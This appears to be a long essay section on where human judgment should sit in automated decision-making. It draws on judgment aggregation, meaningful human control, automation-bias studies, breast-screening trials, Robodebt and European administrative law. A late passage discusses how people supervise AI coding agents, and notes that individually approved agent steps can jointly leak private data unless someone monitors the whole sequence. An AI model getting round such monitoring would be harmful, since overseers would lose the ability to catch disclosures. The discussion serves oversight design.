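The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, but not if they vote directly on liability. According to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts, and Philip Pettit generalised it as the discursive dilemma. It can arise in any group that must base a decision on several premises, and List and Pettit mention committees that award promotions, prizes and contracts.

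A different way of counting won't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that when issues are connected in this way, no method can meet all of these reasonable requirements: work for any consistent opinions the members hold, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The contract case shows why. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two that there was a breach, and two that the defendant *isn't* liable. A method that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself by holding that the defendant breached a valid contract but isn't liable. If it rejects them, the court also contradicts itself, by holding that he is liable even though there was no valid contract and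 no breach.

The court has to give up one of the requirements. In practice it usually stops treating all propositions alike, and either votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, or votes on the conclusion and ignores the premises. Voting on the premises gives the court reasons that support its verdict and that it can apply to later cases. Voting on the conclusion follows the view of the two judges out of three who think the defendant should win. Somebody has to choose between the two methods, preferably before the case arises, because judges who chose afterwards would know which side they were helping.

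The dilemma creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a human panel to have the final say over a program. In one office, three caseworkers could vote on a claimant's income and tenancy and let a program apply the law to the majority's answers. In another, the same three could vote on the program's proposed outcome. Human judgment decides the claim in both offices, yet one might pay and the other refuse. This doesn't prove that early judgment is as good as late judgment, because the three judges in the dilemma form all their opinions at about the same time.

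### Tracking and tracing

Early judgment matters only if it governs what happens later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They built on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is her own. They extended the theory to actions that people carry out through machines.

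Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. A system can give correct answers without meeting this condition. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures in its data had snow in them. It did well until it was shown a husky in the snow, which it got wrong. A benefits model might similarly flag claims from one branch office because that branch handled most of the mistaken claims in its data.

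Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of its designers, legislators or other policy-makers, not only those of its operator. The welfare program tracks the legislators' view of hardship if its threshold changes when their view does. But it fails to track their reasons in the case of the man with his sister's children, because they would want to keep the children out of care, and the program's output would be the same if the children didn't exist.

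The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, how it may affect people, and that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

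Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that control doesn't require a person to be close to the outcome in space or time. They disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, who hold that someone must always decide on an attack shortly before it happens. They also argue that being present isn't enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has no meaningful control, even though she acts at the last moment.

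Their two conditions don't guarantee that anybody judged well, or at all. Tracing requires only that someone be in a position to understand the system, so a director could satisfy it without ever having thought about the claimants. Tracking doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant, so a program that refused as many claims as possible might track a finance ministry's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still pursue bad aims. The conditions do help to show how judgment can affect an outcome from a distance.

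### Monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction

Tracking and tracing cover the whole history of a system. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, focus on what a person can do while it runs. They treat the human as the outside source in an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and carry on with the answer. In their scheme, a question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs. They distinguish three arrangements.

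| Arrangement | What the person can do | Counterpart in the theory of computation | Example in a welfare office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Stop the process, but not change its result | A total function, which the machine computes without her | A supervisor can block a refusal but can't alter it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, and her answer is the output | A many-one reduction | A caseworker reads a score and chooses to grant or refuse |
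| Involved interaction | Answer more than one real question, perhaps with no limit | A Turing reduction | A caseworker and a program go back and forth over wages, missing payslips and the household |

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential. The person can add her values and knowledge at several points, and may notice a mistake before it reaches the output. But it becomes harder to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake, because each answer affects the next question.

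They also observe that if a program asks a fixed list of questions one at a time, the result is computationally equivalent to asking one enormous question at the end. The timing would make little difference to an ideal oracle, but it makes a big difference to a person, because combining 20 yes-or-no questions produces a single choice among $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, options. The best reason to spread a person's judgment over the process is that people can't make such a large choice all at once.

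The classification covers only what people contribute during a run, so it leaves out the work of legislators who spent months debating a rule that a program now applies. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects more generally to talk of "the loop" because the term reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to a single dimension. A scale that runs from no real questions to any number of them may do the same. "Trivial" is also a misleading word for a supervisor's power to stop a refusal if stopping it keeps someone in her home for another month.

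*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classifies human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. For example, supervisors in two offices might both review refusal letters just before they go out. In the first office, the letters go out unless the supervisor objects, so her role is corrective. In the second, no letter goes out until the supervisor signs it, so her role is constitutive. If both supervisors fall ill, the first office sends out unchecked refusals and the second builds up a backlog. The fact that a person acts at final review therefore doesn't determine what she contributes.

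### Can early judgment foresee enough?

The case of the man with his sister's children seems to support the objection that people who judge early don't know the facts of later cases. Hart made this point about rule-makers who settle cases in advance, and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic raises the related worry that judgment can be too remote from an outcome to control it. If some facts come to light only at the end, perhaps a person has to be there to judge them.

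People sometimes fail to foresee things because thinking ahead takes time and effort. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole, who distinguishes what people could foresee from what they do foresee. Two companies signing a contract could easily foresee a rise in the price of oil, but they may not think of it, or may not find it worth the effort to write in a clause. Similarly, an official could have thought of relatives who take in children. More time would have helped the people who set the threshold, but they can't consider everything, and at some point dealing with surprises as they come takes less work than trying to anticipate them.

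Unforeseen facts make it important that somebody can judge individual cases, but they don't show that this must happen at the moment of choice. The man may mention the children at an interview, in a letter after the refusal, or when the landlord gives him notice. The office needs someone with the power to act when he does. As with the Australian disability scheme, no list can guarantee that the program will pass an unusual case to a person. Letting claimants ask for a person themselves would be safer, although this helps only those who know they can.

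### Deadlines

A better argument for the claim that judgment belongs at a fixed stage is that some harm is irreversible. A hearing is useless to the man once the children are in care. Some purposes of judgment therefore have a deadline, and final review is attractive because it always comes before the outcome takes effect.

But a deadline allows any stage that comes early enough. If $W(d)$ is the set of stages at which judgment would serve its purpose in decision $d$, the purpose requires only that

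$$\sigma(d) \in W(d)$$

The fixed-stage claim would follow if $W(d)$ always contained the same single stage. $W(d)$ varies even among benefit claims, since an appeal may come soon enough to restore a small supplement but too late to save a home.

An office can also have people exercise judgment at different stages for different outcomes. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model for distributing humanitarian aid that may put households in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. People also set some of its parameters in advance. The model may not reject anyone because a mistaken rejection would deprive someone of aid, whereas a mistaken place in the queue may waste a trip. The model has been tried only on an artificial population, so it illustrates a design but is not yet evidence that the design works.

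Sometimes a person has too little time to exercise judgment at the moment of choice. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise someone crossing the road away from a marked crossing. For about four seconds it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

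An attentive driver might have braked without a warning, so the crash doesn't prove that nobody could have judged in time. But a driver who waited for the system's warning would have had no time to judge. The people who could have weighed the danger properly were those who decided, long before the crash, what the car should recognise and when it should alert the driver.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that pilots can override the systems that steer aircraft away from each other, but normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. A pilot should therefore check before the flight that the system will let her do what she ought to do, or have others check. If she could have checked and didn't, she may be responsible for a collision that she could no longer prevent when it happened.

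### Judgment everywhere and nowhere

If people may judge at any stage, each may leave it to someone else. The legislators expect the office to deal with hardship. The manager relies on caseworkers to catch unusual cases, the caseworkers trust the score, and the tribunal defers to the office's expertise. The man can then lose the flat without anyone having exercised judgment, because everyone thought it would happen at another stage.

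Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case of this kind. The programmers know the limits of a weapon but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for it, as the tracing condition requires. Chiodo and colleagues warn of the same danger when an operator defers to the machine while its designers rely on the operator to keep it safe.

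This is the most serious of the three objections because it describes something that organisations are likely to do, but it doesn't justify the fixed-stage claim. If nobody exercised judgment in the man's case, the process failed to meet the necessity claim too. A compulsory final check can also make the problem worse, because everyone earlier in the process can rely on the supervisor. Celantano's unread letter went out in the deputy commissioner's name, but that didn't ensure that anyone had weighed its contents.

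A compulsory final check has one practical advantage, which is that an inspector can easily find out whether someone signed a refusal. Checking whether a manager thought seriously about a threshold is much harder. Chiodo and colleagues also find it simpler to identify a person's contribution when she acts only at the beginning and end. But the man needed someone to consider the children, and a signature is evidence only that someone was present.

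An organisation can avoid the danger by stating, for each kind of decision, who must judge what and when, and by giving that person the information and power to do it. The stage it writes down, $\sigma(d)$ in the earlier notation, can differ between decisions. It can be the interview for one kind of claim and the design of the program for another. The welfare office should be able to say who was supposed to notice that a refusal would break up a household. If it names the supervisor, it has to show her more than a score.

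## What happens to outcomes when the human is placed at different stages?

Most experiments study people at one stage, where a machine proposes an answer and a person accepts or changes it. There is less evidence about people at other stages, and it comes mainly from breast screening, software agents and an Australian benefits scheme that went badly wrong.

### The person who signs at the end

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies may make things worse by letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms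 on the grounds that somebody will check them. He proposed instead that agencies justify the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan before anyone uses the algorithm.

One reason for his pessimism is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group chose the right grade 46% of the time and the least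 experienced group 20%. The researchers planted these errors, and real ones are usually rarer, which probably makes them harder to catch.

Newer software hasn't removed the problem. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all just taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, while those who received sound advice scored 85%.

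People also sometimes rely too little on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight. A rule that only requires a reviewer's signature does not stop her from deferring too much or too little.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automated flight had to fly by hand. They stalled the plane and 228 people died. Public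 accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on a design that had left them so little practice.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable for its 2018 self-driving car crash, and the people who had decided what the car should recognise weren't charged. The driver, who was partly to blame, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Pairs against the better partner

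A reviewer who misses many errors may still be worth having if she catches others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, software alone and the two together. They compared the pair with whichever partner did better alone. Apart from a correction for small samples, their measure was

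$$g = \frac{\text{pair's average} - \text{better partner's average}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Overall, pairs of a person and software did worse than the better of the two working alone ($g$ = −0.23). On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score 2.3 points lower. The pairs did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), so the software usually helped the person.

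The result depended heavily on whether people or the software performed better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the software was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the software's accuracy and the layout the same across different tasks. People classifying bird pictures scored 81% alone, the software 73% and the pair 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the software 73% and the pair 69%.

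The four points lost on the hotel reviews show how poor the participants' overrides must have been. The arithmetic is the same as in the case of the broken leg. If people reversed a fifth of the answers and were right in a share $q$ of those reversals, then

$$0.73 + 0.2\,(2q-1) = 0.69, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 0.4$$

When people overruled the software, they were right less than half the time. They could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they also couldn't tell when the software was wrong.

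In the 2024 results, $g$ measures the pair's distance from the better partner, not how well the pair does, so *Humanwashing* goes too far when it concludes from them that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. If the software's score on hotel reviews rose from 73% to 90% and the pair's from 69% to 80%, the pair would fall further behind the software but make fewer mistakes.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the loss was limited to older systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then repeated the analysis with generative AI, such as chatbots, and an almost entirely new set of papers. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone ($g$ = −0.35 across 171 comparisons), though they did better than people alone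 ($g$ = 0.53).

The newer estimate has its own weakness, because AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Both analyses also use a demanding benchmark, because they calculate $g$ against whichever of the person or the program scored higher, while an office has to choose between them before it knows which will do better. Taking the higher of two noisy scores also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is.

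In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the software's answer, so the loss is mainly evidence about that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between people and software, and they produced too few results to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, which includes more such cases, pairs of people and software did better when they divided the work ($p = 0.031$). The experiments differed in many other ways, so this result is a reason to test division of labour but doesn't yet show that it works.

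### The radiologists who "overrode" the software

Supporters of human review can point to a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports these figures from a 2026 paper in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. Its hospitals used Aidoc software to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

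Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that the software and the radiologist agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them, according to RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists.

These radiologists read the scans themselves, with the software's flags to help them, so "overrode" is misleading. The 2% is the share of scans on which the two readings differed. In 483 of the roughly 700 disagreements, the radiologist found a clot that the software had missed. A supervisor who saw only a proposed result of "no clot" could not have found these clots. The study is therefore good evidence for having a person examine each case, but weak evidence for having one approve results at the end.

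The 2% is also less impressive than it sounds. About one scan in ten showed a clot, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the radiologists about 90% of the time. The miss rate is more informative. The software alone would have missed 15% of the confirmed clots, while the radiologists, who had its help, found 99.2%. But the specialists only settled disagreements, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed could count as a correct "no".

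The team had given a lower figure when it presented the study in December 2024. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports 708 disagreements, with the radiologist right in 77% and the software in 23%. By the earlier arithmetic, a hospital that follows the radiologist instead of the software gets $100(2q-1)$ more correct readings per 100 disagreements, where $q$ is the share in which she is right. The table also covers readers of breast scans in a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*.

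| Readers | Reader right | Software right | Gain per 100 disagreements from following the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwell, as published in 2026 | 88.7% | 11.3% | +77 |
| Northwell, as presented in 2024 | 77.0% | 23.0% | +54 |
| Singapore consultants | 45.5% | 54.5% | −9 |
| Singapore senior residents | 37.4% | 62.6% | −25 |
| Singapore junior residents | 33.2% | 66.8% | −34 |

A hospital in Singapore would have had better results if it had followed the software, even when its consultants disagreed. The comparison isn't quite fair to the consultants, because about 70% of their disagreements with the software concerned women who had cancer. That share is far higher than any screening programme would see, so the study mostly tested whether readers miss cancers and barely tested whether they raise false alarms.

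A person can contribute even where this table shows a low score. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* counted errors on the same scans at three hospitals. The software alone made 43, mostly false alarms, and radiologists alone made 29, mostly missed clots. Together they made 7, 84% fewer than the software and 76% fewer than the radiologists. They could correct each other because they tended to make different mistakes.

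Disagreement rates from different tools are hard to compare. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software's findings differed from the radiologists' reports on 84% of 650 scans, because agreement required the same number, size and location of nodules. The specialist who reviewed the discrepancies agreed with the original report in all but two cases.

### Two years with the same tool

Reviewers disagree with a system less often as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists at another American health system, which began introducing clot-detection software in 2019. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. *Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm* reports that the odds of disagreement also fell at Northwell, by about 8% a quarter, or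 almost two-fifths over six quarters.

Out of every 100 flags, the radiologists accepted 18 more in the second year than in the first. This could be learning or automation bias. The radiologists may have learned to trust a good tool that caught clots they used to miss, or they may have accepted false flags and put 18 patients at risk of taking blood thinners unnecessarily. The acceptance rate would be the same in both cases. Deaths among patients and the share of scans with a diagnosed clot barely changed after the software arrived, which is evidence against widespread serious harm but doesn't show which explanation is right.

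An inspector can't measure how careful a radiologist is by counting the flags she rejects. The software showed a preview of each clot it flagged, and the researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over it. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of the flags agreed with the software 91% of the time. Those who rarely did it and those who did it most both agreed 81% of the time. Some radiologists may have rejected flags because they ignored the tool, and others because they had examined its findings closely.

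These radiologists weren't final reviewers either, because they had usually started looking at a scan before they knew what the software had found. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after she had opened the scan.

### One reader or two

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all of the women are healthy. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to software-supported reading, in which software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms.

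Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the new arrangement needed 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692). Radiologists found 338 cancers with it and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size, and the false-alarm rate rose only slightly.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some grow too slowly ever to harm anyone. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at interval cancers in the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, and they include many that the readers missed. There were 82 in the group with software and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. The sensitivity of screening, which is the share of all these cancers that it caught, was

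$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \quad\text{with software, and}\quad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\% \quad\text{without}$$

The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, which met the trial's standard that the new arrangement be at most 20% worse. Screening with software caught 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused trouble.

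MASAI supports moving radiologists away from scans where a second reading adds little. It doesn't show that this change led to the extra cancers being found, because the radiologists were also guided by the software's marks. A trial that hid the marks could separate the two effects. The radiologists were experienced and used one AI system in one region of Sweden, so a programme with less experienced radiologists might do worse with a single reader per scan.

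The German PRAIM study tried a different order, with the software checking the radiologist's judgment after she had made it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, of whom 260,739 had scans read with AI support. Two radiologists still read every scan. The software labelled the scans it rated as normal, but it flagged those it rated as highly suspicious only if a radiologist had judged them clear, and then prompted her to look again.

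With the software, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The software prompted radiologists to look again 3,959 times. They accepted the prompt in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second reader might have spotted some of those anyway. PRAIM was far larger than MASAI but is weaker evidence of cause, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. The researchers adjusted for differences in readers and scans but couldn't rule out unmeasured ones.

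### A safety officer and a committee

All these radiologists judge one scan at a time, so some faults are almost invisible to them. At the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the average radiologist read about ten of these scans a month, and about one in ten showed a clot. Suppose the software began missing 30% of clots instead of 15% after the hospital bought a new scanner. The average radiologist would go from catching a miss roughly every seven months to catching one every three or four, and could easily attribute the change to luck. The whole health system handled at least 1,200 scans a month, so someone who saw all the results would see the misses rise from about 18 a month to 36.

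*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In its radiology example, software checks head scans for bleeding. In real-time oversight, a radiologist overrides a wrong output for the patient she is assessing. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer looks for trends across many patients. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance when a compliance officer has the hospital retrain a model. A governance committee can also restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor.

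The layers depend on each other. The safety officer learns about false alarms from the radiologists' corrections, so she can't count mistakes that they fix without recording them. Radiologists can't do the committee's job, because they can correct reports but can't withdraw the tool from other hospitals. At Northwell, pooled data showed that disagreement between radiologists and the software varied between social groups, a pattern that no single radiologist was likely to notice.

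*Keeping an Eye on AI* presents a framework but does not test whether hospitals with these layers harm fewer patients. Gaube and colleagues have applied it on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers could each assume the other was responsible.

### From approving steps to watching the work

A software agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. A person can approve every step, or let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined which approach people take. Much of its data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands.

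New users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn is a stretch of work between two human messages. These two changes are compatible because someone who has already approved a step has less reason to interrupt it. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and interrupting when needed (being "on the loop").

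Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions bring in a person when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confident and mistaken, as the benefit program would be about the man with his sister's children.

The study can't show whether experienced users get better results this way, because Anthropic measured how people supervised its own product, not how many harmful actions they prevented. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten, so the figures may not reflect a change in any one person's habits. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change, which a welfare office can't do once it has sent a letter.

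Another reason to review longer sequences of work is that steps that seem reasonable individually can cause harm together. An agent in the welfare office might open a claimant's file, copy her address into a spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet to a contractor. A caseworker might sensibly approve each step, yet together they disclose private data. In July 2026, OpenAI described monitoring sequences of actions. Someone who sees the whole sequence can notice the disclosure, but she can prevent it only if she sees the sequence before the email is sent. An office could let the agent read and draft freely, then have a person review the whole sequence before anything is sent outside the office.

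### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human officers from the routine checking of welfare debts. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes the change. The government had long compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with tax records. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer investigated and could ask an employer for payslips. From 2016 the government automatically sent recipients letters telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't, the system divided their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. The government was soon starting about 20,000 reviews a week, about as many as officers had previously handled in a year.

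Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. She reports everything correctly. The system divides her $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 of income. An officer with her payslips would quickly see the mistake. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes years later.

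The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated only by averaging had no valid basis. By then it had demanded about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

The missing officers were only part of the problem. The scheme began with a manual version in which staff carried out the reviews, and that version also used averaging. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Officers who had to apply the averaging rule could have sent out the same debts. They would have helped if they had kept both the duty to get real payslips and the power to drop a debt.

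People later in the process did find the error. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against those rulings but went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but couldn't change the system that produced it, and those who could change the system didn't act on the rulings.

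### What one task can teach about another

It is tempting to line these cases up and conclude that people do well when they read scans and badly when they sign letters. But the cases differ in much besides the stage. Let $Y(s,t)$ be the outcome when a person judges at stage $s$ of task $t$. The effect of moving her from stage $s$ to stage $s'$ is

$$Y(s',t) - Y(s,t)$$

with the same task in both terms. MASAI comes closest to measuring this, because chance alone determined which women had one arrangement and which had the other. A comparison between Swedish mammograms and Australian debts changes the task, the software, the law and the people all at once.

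The rule that overrides help only if more than half of them are right is safer to apply in other settings, because it holds for any task with yes-or-no answers. But an organisation has to measure whether its own reviewers' overrides meet this threshold, and measure again whenever the software improves. For example, a hospital's readers may be more accurate than its current tool but less accurate than the next version.

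A welfare office could run its own trial by randomly assigning claims to either an interview before they are scored or a final review before the decision letter is sent. With a few thousand claims, it could learn which arrangement makes fewer common mistakes, but rare mistakes are harder to compare. If one refusal in a thousand would break up a household, each arrangement would have about ten such cases in 10,000 refusals. If interviews caught seven and final review caught four, chance could easily explain the difference. The office would need grounds other than its own figures to decide whether interviewers or final reviewers should be responsible for catching these cases.

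## Where does the law on automated decisions place the human?

The law often settles where a person must act, so a welfare office isn't entirely free to choose whether to use people as interviewers or as final reviewers. European courts and legislators have given different answers. Italy's highest administrative court looks for human judgment in the design of the software, while a German statute reserves some kinds of decision for officials. EU law mostly gives people rights against decisions made without real human involvement.

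### Discretion in the design of the tool

In 2015, Italy's education ministry hired teachers under a national plan and used software to assign them to posts. Some upper-secondary teachers received posts far from home, in subjects and types of school they had never taught in. Within weeks, colleagues who ranked below them got the local posts they had asked for.

The teachers sued, complaining that nobody knew how the algorithm worked and that no official had assessed their individual situations. The Consiglio di Stato, the highest administrative court, ruled for them in *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, n. 2270* (2019), but it did not object to leaving officials out. The court favoured full automation when an authority must rank many applications on objective data and has no discretion, because software is fast and can't be careless or malicious as an official can.

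The court treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule in mathematical form because people had written the rule that the software applied. Software has no discretion of its own, so the rule must supply a definite answer for every case, however improbable. Officials must therefore exercise their discretion when they build the tool, and must keep testing and updating it. They must also be able to explain who wrote the rule, how they developed it, and which data and priorities it uses, so that a judge can review all of it. The ministry lost because it couldn't explain why it had sent experienced teachers hundreds of kilometres away when the statute required it to go through each teacher's preferred provinces in order.

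It is easier to write a rule that gives a definite answer in every case than one that always gives a good answer. The court also expects the rule's answers to be reasonable, but a threshold that suits most claimants can still be wrong for a man who looks after his sister's children. The mistake may go unnoticed until he sues, and the court accepts that a judge may be the first human to assess what the software did.

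In December 2019 the same court decided a similar dispute about teachers' transfers in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*. A lower court had objected that the ministry handed the whole procedure to an algorithm. The Consiglio di Stato again ruled for the teachers because the system was opaque, but it rejected the broader objection, seeing no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of decisions that involve discretion. It did require that the responsible authority be able to verify the results, and that the process include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automatic decision.

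This requirement is compatible with the court's enthusiasm in April for leaving people out if being able to reject a result differs from approving every result. An official who could inspect the assignments and withdraw the absurd ones would satisfy the December ruling, even if she never looked at most of them. The court called its model "human in the loop", but it described people as setting up or controlling software before, during or after its operation, so it didn't tie the human contribution to one moment.

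Whether an automated decision gets full review depends on which court hears the case. Marongiu, an Italian scholar of administrative law, describes a 2023 decision by the regional administrative tribunal of Lazio on software that assigns substitute teachers. The tribunal held that the ministry was acting as an employer under private law when it used the software, and that the ordinary courts should hear the dispute.

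### Decisions that need no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when the law leaves it a choice of what to do, such as whether to close a restaurant that has broken a hygiene rule. It has a margin of judgment when courts largely accept its view of whether a legal condition is met, as they do with an examiner's assessment of an essay.

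German authorities have made little use of this section since it came into force in 2017, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026), which gives broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as examples. Some German scholars doubted whether an automated decision could be an administrative act at all, because no official declares an intention. The majority in *Pintarich* had a similar worry. But German law already treats some permits as granted if the authority doesn't answer in time, so an administrative act doesn't always need an official who intends it.

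Section 35a allows some decisions that require judgment to be automated. A statute might make a permit depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". German courts can fully review the authority's reading of such a phrase and replace it with their own, so the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. But it still has to weigh competing interests, which is judgment in the ordinary sense. Some scholars therefore want to read section 35a as barring automation in these cases too, but others find no support for that reading in the section's legislative history.

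An authority can also reduce its own discretion, for example by adopting internal guidelines that require it to treat certain cases alike. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case for automation. If courts allow it, officials can make it possible to automate a decision otherwise reserved for humans by weighing the considerations in advance, much as the chief executive of the Australian disability scheme does by publishing a list.

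If an authority automates a decision without permission, the decision is usually unlawful but not void. An official can't repair it by approving it afterwards, so the authority must open new proceedings and make a new decision. If the decision also required discretion, it may be void from the start.

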